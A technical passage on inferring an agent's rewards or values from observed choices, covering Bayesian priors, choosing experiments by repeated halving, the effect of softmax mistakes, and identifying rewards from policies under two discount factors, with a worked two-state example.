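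The Bayesian approach of Chan, Sandholtz and Yousefi replaces the set with probabilities. For data set 1, these come entirely from the prior. With a uniform prior over directions, the probability that the commuter would take the express is 39% if the analyst measures time in minutes and 23% if in hours.

### Collecting data that settle the question

We would learn more about how the commuter chooses a train from the first morning at the new station than from another thousand mornings on the old routes. Amin and Singh prove a more general result. When the experimenter can choose the environments, the number of experiments needed grows only logarithmically with the precision required.

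When only one ratio is unknown, the analyst can narrow its range by repeated halving. The analyst offers a choice whose answer changes at $13, the middle of the range from $8 to $18, and keeps whichever half the answer supports. Four offers narrow the range to about 60 cents, and seven narrow it to less than 10 cents. The estimate then rests on observed answers instead of an arbitrary pick from the original range.

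Halving assumes that the agent never makes a mistake. A commuter who follows the softmax weights from data set 3, with a value of time of $12, would accept an offer of 30 minutes for $6.50 on 37% of mornings. One such answer at the start would permanently confine the search to the range from $13 to $18, which excludes the true value. Mistakes also become more likely as the offers approach the true value. An analyst would have to repeat each offer many times or fit a softmax model to all the answers, which brings back the entropy term's assumptions about how people err.

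In a Markov decision process, the analyst may be unable to choose the environment but may find records from two environments. Cao and colleagues proved that, for agents with an entropy bonus, policies under two discount factors can be enough to determine the reward up to a constant.

The two-state example is small enough to solve by hand. With a discount factor of 0.9 and a temperature of 1, the agent chooses the action that leads to state 2 on 90% of visits to either state, so the log-odds are 2.20. With a discount factor of 0.5, it does so on 77% of visits, and the log-odds are 1.22. Let D be how much more the agent values being in state 2 than in state 1. Writing out the formula for the feasible rewards under each discount factor and equating the two shows that D is the same in both, and that

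2.20 − 1.22 = (0.9 − 0.5) × D,

so D is about 2.44. The immediate reward for going rather than staying in state 1 is then 2.20 − 0.9 × 2.44 = 0, and the reward for being in state 2 is 2.20 + 0.1 × 2.44 = 2.44.

Dividing by the difference between the discount factors also makes D sensitive to small errors when the two factors are close. If the second agent's discount factor is 0.85 instead of 0.5, the true share is 88.8%, and an estimate of 88% gives a D of 4.1 instead of 2.44. With a second discount factor of 0.5, a slightly larger error, 76% instead of 77.2%, gives 2.6. Records from similar environments are therefore the least useful, although they are the easiest to find. The numerical test by Cao and colleagues avoided this problem because its two discount factors were far apart and its policies were exact.

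The analyst must also know both discount factors and the temperature, and assume that the reward is the same in both records. A rise in interest rates provides the variation the method needs, because it makes a firm discount the future more heavily. But interest rates often rise when demand is strong, and if the firm's profits also changed, the analyst would wrongly attribute the whole change in behaviour to discounting.
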